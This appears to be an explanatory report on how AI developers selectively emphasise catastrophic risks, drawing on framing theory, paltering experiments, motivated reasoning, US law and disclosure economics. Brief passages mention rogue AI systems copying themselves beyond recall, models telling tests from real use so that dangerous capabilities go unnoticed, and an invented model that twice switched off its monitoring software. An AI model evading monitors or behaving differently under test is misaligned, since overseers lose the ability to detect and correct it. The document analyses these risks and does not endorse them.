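# Selective emphasis in AI developers' public statements about catastrophic risk

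## What AI developers say about catastrophic risk, and where they say it

AI developers are companies that build large general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Several of them warn publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or society-wide damage, up to human extinction. They give some of these risks more attention than others, and critics complain both that they say too much and that they say too little. Selective emphasis means giving some risks much more attention, and others much less, than they would get under a baseline, which is an independent ranking or measurement of the risks. Anyone with the texts and a baseline can check for selective emphasis, but the reason for it is harder to establish. An executive may talk about a danger because doing so helps the company or because the danger worries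 them, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

### Three kinds of catastrophic risk

Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to cause large-scale harm. The usual example is a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

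Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI described a case of this in a 2026 policy paper, in which rogue systems copy themselves and people cannot easily recall them. The company proposed that governments coordinate "containment playbooks" for that event.

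Structural risk comes from how developers and states interact, and it can arise without terrorists misusing AI or AI systems disobeying people. The clearest example is racing, in which a company that would like to stop and check its system continues because it expects its rivals to continue. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold, and that some of them cited competitors as the reason.

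Bengio and colleagues sort the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two categories roughly match misuse and loss of control, but the chapters on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy, and no risk chapter is about racing. A company that never mentioned the race would therefore seem thorough when judged by these categories, but evasive if they included racing.

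### Where developers speak

Executives reach the general public mainly through essays and interviews. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Journalists and politicians also read such pieces and quote them for years. No outsider has to approve them, so the author chooses which risk to discuss, how to describe it and when to publish. The usual penalty for a one-sided account is criticism after publication.

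In a safety framework, a company describes the dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and what it plans to do if it finds them. The main readers are researchers, regulators and the company's own staff. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these practices remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. A company can generally revise its framework. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it replaced binding promises about its own conduct with recommendations for the whole industry.

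Companies often release a model with a system card, a technical report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Specialists read these cards closely, but most other people never see one. The company writes the card and runs many of the tests itself, though outside testers examine parts of the work. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI for the range of outside testers it uses. Even a candid card can be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release.

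Legislators and officials receive testimony and lobbying papers. Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years. A witness who knowingly lies to Congress can face prosecution, and committee members can challenge testimony on the spot. Lobbying letters face less scrutiny, and a company can leave the lobbying to a trade association instead of signing a letter itself. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 315, an Illinois bill on the safety of the most advanced AI systems.

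Securities filings face the strictest scrutiny. US rules require a company that wants to sell shares to the public to disclose its "risk factors", the things that could harm its business. These filled 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, can review a filing and ask for changes, and investors can sue if it misleads them. But this scrutiny is meant to protect investors' money, so even human extinction appears in a filing as a risk to shareholders.

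### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the industry's best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

The statement carried weight because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading developers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed too, as CIO Dive reported at the time, but nobody from Amazon did, and neither did Meta's leaders.

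Some readers were suspicious at once. The Los Angeles Times also asked, in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

The statement gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't explain how it would come about. People who fear engineered plagues and people who fear runaway machines could therefore both sign it, which probably helped it attract such a broad coalition. Altman's signature shows that in 2023 he was willing to put AI in the same class as nuclear war, but not which of the three kinds of risk he had in mind or what he thought his own company should do about it.

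### How the companies speak now

The most convenient record of positions since then is the *AI Safety Index*, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, has outside experts grade developers on their safety practices. One of its 37 indicators covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders talk about catastrophic outcomes. The institute is not neutral, since it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. The indicator also favours warnings, so a chief executive who honestly thinks the danger is small, and says so, will do badly on it. The entries are therefore more useful as a collection of quotations than as a judgment of who says enough about the risk.

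The middle column of the table condenses the Future of Life Institute's entries from July 2025 and those it updated that December. The right-hand column gives 2026 statements, most of them from the edition that closed its evidence on 3 June. The institute does not grade Microsoft or Nvidia. Nvidia makes the chips that most developers depend on, and its entry is based on a September 2026 interview with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

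| Company | Up to the end of 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaders warn of extreme risks regularly and unprompted | Amodei warned in September, Ortutay reported, that within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet |
| OpenAI | Leaders sometimes discuss extreme risks; Altman's tone grew more optimistic | Proposed plans for containing rogue systems; Altman joined calls in September to slow development |
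| Google DeepMind | Hassabis raises extreme risks often in interviews; the leaders of Google, its parent, do not | Hassabis would support a pause if others joined; Google's chief executive spoke of jobs and the digital divide |
| Meta | Leaders rarely address extreme risks and sometimes dismiss them | Revised safety framework covers more catastrophic risks |
| xAI | Company silent; its founder Elon Musk warns often | Musk told a jury that AI "could kill us all" |
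| Microsoft | Chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement | Not graded |
| Nvidia | Not graded | Huang sees a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and no need for new rules |
| DeepSeek (China) | Leaders silent; a researcher and a policy head began to speak of AI's dangers late in 2025 | No new statement in the institute's entry |

The table suggests that people at the same company often describe AI risk differently. Hassabis compares it with climate change and publicly worries about deceptive systems, while Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "The biggest risk could be missing out". It is unclear which of them speaks for Google. The same difficulty arises at xAI, where the founder talks about extinction but the company doesn't mention it in its own channels.

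Positions also change over time. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he asked senators for federal licensing. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and wrote that life through the coming transition would feel "impressive but manageable". The warnings returned in 2026. At Meta, the change was partly due to staffing. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist who called fears of extinction "complete B.S.", left in November 2025, and the institute removed his remarks from Meta's entry. His absence makes the company look more worried, whether or not anyone who stayed has changed their mind.

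Developers' silence about catastrophic risk also has various causes. DeepSeek's founder rarely speaks in public, and Beijing has reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so outsiders can learn very little about its staff's beliefs from its silence. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, does not discuss extreme risk in its corporate communications, but its chief executive signed a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

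Some of these entries deserve scepticism. The institute's definition of the indicator excludes formal safety frameworks, but the main evidence for Meta's new seriousness is its framework. The same entry includes a warning about bioweapons that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote before he joined the company. The evidence for Microsoft is one signature from 2023, which is a poor guide to what the company says today.

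The table also doesn't show which kind of risk each speaker emphasizes. In a 2024 interview, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI, and that he thought the concern about bioweapons was reasonable. He put deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks". So he gave much more weight to structural risk and misuse than to loss of control. Meta was then giving its models away for anyone to download, and a fear of concentrated power fits that strategy, though many people with no commercial interest in AI share the fear.

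### Emphasis without falsehood

Communication scholars would call what Zuckerberg was doing framing, a term that carries no accusation. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice, understand and remember. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, but it need not do all four. The 2023 statement defines a problem (extinction) and ranks it morally (next to nuclear war). It offers hardly any remedy, and it gives the cause only as "AI", without mentioning the companies that build it.

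Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read an equally accurate description of the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

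The two descriptions in that experiment are equivalent, as subtraction confirms. Developers usually use *emphasis framing* instead, which draws the audience's attention to some considerations and away from others. Entman also gives an example of this, from survey research on AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Because these two questions aren't equivalent, a critic who wants to call either one slanted first needs a baseline for how much weight civil liberties and public health deserve.

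A falsehood is easier to deal with than selective emphasis. If a company announced that its model had passed a safety test it had failed, the test record would show that the claim was false. Evidence can also count against Huang's claim of a "0% chance". Pichai said in Paris only that missing out *could* be the biggest risk, which no record will refute, but an audience that takes the hint will think more about falling behind and less about anything else. Entman adds that communicators make such choices consciously or unconsciously, so finding a frame in a text does not prove that its author intended it.

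### Exaggeration and minimisation

Critics accuse developers of both exaggerating and understating catastrophic risk. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, a smaller French developer, made the first accusation in 2026. He said that warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics", and that some large companies use inflated fears to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller competitors such as his own. Huang thinks that executives who frighten the public "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026), though he also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia's sales would suffer if governments acted on the fear.

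Critics also say that AI developers minimise the risk. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, said in the 2026 index, for which he was a panellist, that chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, accused Anthropic of "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its prospectus, although the institute says the company's leaders have been among the most consistent in warning of extreme risks.

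A company can both exaggerate and play down catastrophic risk, because the two complaints can concern different risks. Mensch in effect makes both, since he thinks the big developers talk too much about extinction and that the largest danger in the near future is AI's influence over how people think and vote. A company might likewise overstate how soon its models could get out of control while saying almost nothing about how its race with rivals affects everyone's caution. Neither complaint can be tested until the accuser specifies the risk and where the company spoke about it.

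## What separates misleading emphasis from ordinary advocacy

An accuser who shows that a company talks constantly about bioweapons and hardly ever about racing other developers has established selective emphasis, but everyone who argues a case is selective. A defence lawyer leaves out the evidence against her client, and a chief executive with ten minutes before a committee has to omit most of what he knows. Selection becomes objectionable when people rely on the speaker for a fair picture and come away with a false one.

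### How a true statement misleads

"Logic and Conversation" (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice, gives the standard account of how people work out what a speaker has left unsaid. Grice argued that they normally assume the speaker is cooperating and draw inferences from that assumption. One of the rules they expect the speaker to follow is the maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more.

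In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one wants to visit a friend. She asks where the friend lives, and her companion answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." She needs the name of the town and assumes he would tell her if he knew it, so she concludes that he doesn't. If he does know, he has given her a false belief without saying anything false. Similarly, when a company's safety page describes one danger in detail, readers assume that the company would have mentioned a second serious danger if it had found one.

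Grice noted that a speaker can also opt out openly by saying that he can't say more. A company that writes "we have left out some results for security reasons" withholds information, but its readers know that some results are missing.

The inference also depends on the audience assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. Jurors don't expect a defence lawyer to volunteer the weak points of her case, so her silence about them doesn't mislead them. A doctor who recommended an operation without mentioning its death rate would badly mislead her patient, even if she selected her facts the same way the lawyer does.

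Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that speakers can do wrong even when their words are true, though they often feel otherwise. In one of her cases, a man who wants to kill a woman with a severe peanut allergy cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in, he truthfully says no, but hardly anyone would think better of him for avoiding a lie.

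Saul rejects the usual defence of misleading, that the listener shares the blame because she draws the false conclusion herself. She argues that a victim's carelessness doesn't make the person who exploits it less guilty. She allows that courtrooms may be different, because an opposing lawyer there has the job of asking follow-up questions. Nobody has that job when a person reads a company's blog post. Members of a congressional committee can ask follow-up questions, but only if they know enough to think of them.

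### Experiments on paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as deceiving people with true statements, and treats it as a third form of deception, beside lying and passively failing to correct a mistake. It gives the example of a seller whose sales have grown for ten years but who expects them to be flat next year. When a buyer asks about next year, the seller replies that sales have grown consistently for ten years.

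"Artful Paltering" (Rogers et al., 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on negotiation. In the first pilot, 100 people recruited online sorted nine deceptive acts into lies, omissions and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. They got 7.9 right on average, so the distinction makes sense to people outside the field. In the second pilot, a survey of 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, 52 percent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 percent said they told outright lies that often.

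One experiment tested whether people would give up money to palter instead of lying. The 550 participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year, to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either tell the truth or flatly deny any problems. Others could either tell the truth or palter by saying that the car had started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Participants earned a dollar if the car sold, and they knew that the chance of a sale was 30 percent with the truth, 60 percent with the palter and 80 percent with the lie. Although the lie paid better, 55 percent of those who could lie did so, compared with 71 percent of those who could palter.

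Another experiment tested how paltering affects the other party. Eighty students each played the owner of land worth far more to a commercial developer than to a home builder. The buyer, a trained assistant of the researchers, always planned a commercial development. When the seller asked about this, the assistant told the truth, lied, or paltered, for example by saying that the firm had only ever developed residential property.

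| What the buyer did | Sellers who believed that the plan was commercial | Average lowest price that sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, as sellers rated it after learning the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The differences between paltering and lying in this table are small enough to be due to chance. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted the palterers as much as they trusted the honest buyers. In a further online experiment with 155 people, those who discovered a palter also judged it about as harshly as a lie.

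In an experiment with 98 pairs who bargained over an online chat, buyers told to palter (mislead with true statements) rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had misled rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway. Paltering wasn't clearly profitable. Palterers who made a deal earned $1.6 million more in the game's money, but 15 percent of their negotiations failed, compared with 2 percent of the others, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers included the failed negotiations.

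The last experiment compared palters (true statements meant to mislead) given in answer to a direct question with unprompted ones. The 255 participants, who played the seller, rated their own ethics at 2.74 when the buyer had asked and 3.41 when he hadn't. This suggests that people would object more to a misleading answer at a hearing than to the same words in a press release.

The gap in self-perception is probably the most useful finding for the dispute about AI developers. A spokesperson who insists that every sentence in a statement was accurate may sincerely feel honest, and the people who complain may still be right that it misled people. It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to developers' public statements. The participants were strangers in one-off bargains, often imaginary ones. The researchers wrote most of the misleading sentences and always revealed the deception afterwards,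 whereas in real life it may never be revealed.

One of the five co-authors, Francesca Gino, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors report who handled the data, three of the other four say she helped collect data only for the survey of managers, and the fourth didn't know. Rogers has posted the survey's data, but the survey's 52 percent figure still deserves more caution than the experiments do.

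### Bias without deceit

The people who paltered in these experiments knew what they were leaving out. Speakers can also give a slanted account without knowing it, because their interests affect what they come to believe. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews evidence that people who want to be accurate tend to use the methods of thinking that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion tend to use those most likely to produce it. They may, for instance, search their memory for supporting examples or examine unwelcome evidence more strictly.

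In one study in her review, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little did. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the claim, heavy and light drinkers did not differ in this way. The women who drank a lot of coffee sincerely doubted the article, because they had held it to a higher standard.

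Kunda also found that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct "seemingly reasonable justifications" for it. Self-interest therefore has less influence on people's conclusions when the evidence is strong and public. An executive would find it hard to persuade himself that a model had passed a test when the whole company had watched it fail. But experts disagree widely about the probability of a future catastrophe, and a clever person can find a respectable argument for almost any ranking of the risks. The head of an AI company could easily conclude, for example, and sincerely, that the race would continue without him, so he may as well stay in it.

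A conclusion that suits a developer's interests can still be true, and the developer may have good reasons for believing it. Motivated framing, meaning selective emphasis that the speaker's interests explain, is therefore a weaker charge than dishonesty. Critics who have evidence only of motivated framing should not allege dishonesty.

### Five questions

These ideas suggest five questions for judging a statement that stresses some risks and neglects others:

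1. Does the speaker know more about the matter than the audience does?
2. Does the speaker claim to inform the audience, rather than to plead a cause?
3. Would the omitted fact change the audience's conclusion?
4. Does the emphasis follow the speaker's interest better than it follows the evidence?
5. Does the emphasis change with the audience?

Superior knowledge matters because an audience without it can't supply what the speaker leaves out. A developer usually has this advantage when it talks about its own models, since it holds test results that nobody else has seen. The advantage is much smaller when it talks about how governments would behave in an AI race, which political scientists may understand better.

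The distinction between informing and advocating comes from Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating by telling them what is relevant. A company that publishes a technical report on a model's safety invites readers to make that assumption, while a company that sends a lobbying letter against a bill doesn't. The type of document is only a first clue, because companies can put an argument inside a report.

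The test counts an omission as misleading only if the omitted fact would change the audience's conclusion. Whether it would depends on the decision the audience faces. A hospital considering connecting a model to its patient records needs to know things that a student who wants help with an essay does not.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the statement is probably misleading, whatever the speaker intended. The answers to the questions about interest and audience are evidence of why the speaker chose that emphasis. They matter to anyone who wants to call the emphasis motivated, but a statement can mislead people even when the speaker had nothing to gain.

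A company's commercial interests help us judge its emphasis only when those interests and the evidence favor emphasizing different risks. Suppose a company sells protection against cyberattacks and talks mostly about cyberattacks. If cyberattacks also rank first in an independent baseline, the company's emphasis is as consistent with honest concern as with salesmanship. An observer would learn more by waiting until the baseline changed and seeing whether the company's emphasis changed too.

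Adapting a statement to its audience is mostly innocent. A doctor uses different words with a patient than with a colleague. Adapting becomes suspicious when the stated risk changes too, as when a company tells legislators that an accident is a remote possibility and tells its insurers that it is likely.

### Two invented cases

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, publishes a page headed "Is our new model safe?" The page reads: "Experts worry most about biological weapons. We tested our model for six weeks, and it gave novices no meaningful help in making one." Both sentences are true, but Larkfield doesn't mention that the model twice switched off the software monitoring it during those six weeks.

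Larkfield knows about the monitoring software but its readers don't, and the page's heading leads them to expect information. The omitted fact would make a hospital hesitate, though perhaps not a student. So the page misleads at least the readers with the most at stake, even if everyone at Larkfield thought the incident was trivial.

Larkfield's motive is harder to establish. The company reported a reassuring result and left out an alarming one, which suits its interest. But if independent experts do rank biological weapons first, that ranking also supports its choice of topic. Its previous releases would help to decide between the two explanations. If it had once published a bad result on biological weapons, that would weaken the theory that it hides whatever hurts sales. If Larkfield also described the incident to investors, that would count against the claim that its staff thought it trivial,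 but only slightly, because lawyers tend to put everything into documents for investors.

In a hypothetical example, a committee funded by AI companies runs a television advertisement against a state senator: "Senator Ruiz voted for a bill that will cost our employers $40 million a year. Tell her we need jobs." The closing frame names the committee as the sponsor. The advertisement omits the bill's purpose, which is to prevent catastrophic accidents, and some viewers would change their minds if they knew it. The committee chooses what to emphasize entirely according to its own interest, and in the suburbs it runs a different version about electricity prices.

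Three of the five answers are therefore yes, but the number of yes answers doesn't decide the matter, and this is still ordinary advocacy. The vote and the bill are public, everyone recognizes an attack advertisement, and the senator can buy one of her own. The committee is excused because nobody relies on it for a balanced account. That excuse would not cover the $40 million figure if it were the highest of several estimates in a study that the committee had kept to itself. Viewers who can discount a partisan's choice of topic would still be unable to discount a number whose source they can't see.

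Some statements can't be clearly classified as misleading or as ordinary advocacy. An essay by a chief executive, such as Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, both explains a technology he knows from the inside and argues for what people should do about it, so readers may fairly take it as either a briefing or a plea. Experts may also disagree about whether an omitted fact matters. Some would call Larkfield's incident an early sign of loss of control and others would call it a software fault, and they can't settle that by examining the rhetoric. A developer that won't describe how its model helped with a pathogen may be protecting the public or itself, and outsiders can't tell which unless it explains the omission. In cases like these, a careful observer can report the selective emphasis without deciding whether it is misleading.

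### Where US courts draw the line

American law gives openly political speech the most freedom. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements in election campaigns. The committee in the invented advertisement would face little legal risk. Companies have less freedom when they address customers or investors.

Advertisers may use puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. In 2000, an appeals court considered Pizza Hut's challenge to Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became misleading once Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough, because customers could then read it as a factual claim. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected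 what people bought. By the same reasoning, "we take safety seriously" is probably puffery, while "outside experts failed to get past our safeguards" is a factual claim.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court considered when a statement of opinion can mislead investors. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in a public share offering that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, or about what it knew, that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer.

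The Court did not require companies to list every fact against their stated opinions, because investors understand that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence. Larkfield would probably have complied with the rule if it had told investors "we believe the model is safe" after one tester out of fifty objected, but not if it had said so without doing any testing.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b), a central US rule against securities fraud, covers half-truths but not pure omissions. If a child eats a whole cake, the Court explained, telling his parents that he had dessert is a half-truth, while not telling them about the cake at all is a pure omission. The case concerned Macquarie Infrastructure, which had a subsidiary that stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. A coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened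 that business, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. Investors sued after customers rented less storage and Macquarie's share price fell by about 41 percent.

This seems to reward companies for saying nothing, although formal models of disclosure suggest that a wary audience should treat silence as a bad sign. The ruling also does not extend to Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes companies liable for omitting required facts when they offer shares to the public. That liability is one reason the risk factors in a prospectus like Anthropic's are so long. Section 11 generally requires no proof that the company meant to deceive, whereas investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to show intent or recklessness.

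Witnesses under oath have more latitude to mislead with true statements than companies addressing investors. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had once had one, but didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have pressed him. The case is an example of Saul's courtroom exception, and it shows that getting a full answer depends heavily on the questioner's skill.

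### California's rule on statements about catastrophic risk

Those doctrines protect customers, investors and courts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers what AI developers tell anyone about catastrophic risk. It forbids frontier developers, whose models take more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about their management of that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The wording covers exaggeration as well as concealment, so a company that overstated its model's destructive capabilities to impress customers could also break the law.

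The statutory definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the everyday one. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition therefore covers loss-of-control risk and much of misuse risk, but not structural risk. A badly misleading account of how competition affects a developer's caution would fall under the clause only if it also misrepresented the covered risks or how the developer manages them.

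The clause exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold. An executive who has sincerely talked himself into a convenient belief meets the first, but he may fail the second if his safety staff had given him strong evidence against that belief. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators added the exemption by amendment. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

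Only the state's attorney general can sue for that penalty. It also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public breaks the law but faces no fine under it. For a company with billions in revenue, a million dollars is a small sum, and the damage to its reputation would probably hurt more.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. The complaint mainly concerned whether OpenAI had kept its commitments, so it did little to clarify what counts as a misleading statement about risk.

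Some people fear that the clause will make developers less candid. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that any statement about catastrophic risk now carries some legal danger, so the safest course for a company is not to discuss the subject in interviews or on its website. The good-faith exemption weakens this argument, but a company may still prefer silence to having to prove its good faith.

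The largest developers can't stay completely silent, however, because the California Legislature also required them to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. This is close to openly opting out, in Grice's sense. Interviews and essays remain voluntary. If the commenter is right, developers will say less in these, where most people hear them, and will be candid only in documents that mainly specialists read.

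### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. It can sometimes act against a practice that is unfair but not deceptive. In a 1984 case, it found that International Harvester had known that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors and had not adequately warned farmers. The commission decided that this silence was unfair, but not deceptive, because the silence did not make any of the company's claims false.

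On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described the subject as alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. In October the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*.

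The FTC's investigation appears to cover what the companies say about safety. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, the subpoenas ask for marketing materials as well as documents about safeguards and recent security incidents. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies promised with what happened. But marketing is only one item on the list, and the incidents seem to have prompted the subpoenas. The FTC has not said that it is examining warnings of catastrophe or the choice of which risks to discuss. Keith noted that it also had not said whether it had found any violation.

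On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states want penalties and, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), court orders against misleading safety claims. OpenAI responded that it had added protections such as parental controls and would keep improving them.

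Most of the allegations against OpenAI concern everyday harms, such as bad medical advice and the encouragement of delusions, but some of the legal demands also bear on catastrophic risk. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that these would restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. If the suits reach judgment, they could matter for statements about larger dangers, because a court may have to decide whether an AI developer's use of "safe" is a boast or a claim of fact.

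## How silence about a risk can mislead

Courts mostly judge what a company has said, but economists have also studied what an audience should conclude when a company says nothing. They first concluded that a sensible audience would assume the worst, so a company with evidence would gain nothing by hiding it. Later work showed that this holds only under demanding conditions.

### Why an audience might see through silence

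*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument now known as unravelling with a box of apples. The buyer knows that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying there were at least three. Likewise, a seller who promises at least six must have exactly six, because with seven he would have promised at least seven.

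Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show the process in stages. Suppose students' GPAs are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least a 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will then assume that a silent student has a GPA of about 2.9, the average for everyone below 3.8. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by revealing their GPAs. Once they do, the estimate for silent students falls to 2.45, so more students reveal theirs, and this continues until only those with the lowest GPA have nothing to gain by doing so.

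If everyone knew that a developer had tested its model for some danger, the same reasoning would apply to the test result. Rivals would add to the pressure to disclose, since a developer with a safe model would publish its result to avoid being confused with the others. But Grossman argued that even a monopolist would have to reveal everything if its customers were suspicious enough.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also pointed out that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", as well as each fact the salesman presents. Otherwise the buyer can't tell whether anything is missing. Readers of a safety report can sometimes repeat a published test, but they rarely have a list of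 all the tests the company ran.

In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact he heard. An executive with ten minutes before a committee is in much the same position as the salesman. The executive will choose facts that flatter the company, but committee members need not be misled if they are as sceptical about what was left out as the buyer is.

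### Why silence often works

In practice companies withhold a lot of information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In one of his explanations, which became a standard model, shareholders don't know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for an uninformed one. Shareholders lower their estimate of the company's value when its manager is silent, but by less than the bad news would justify.

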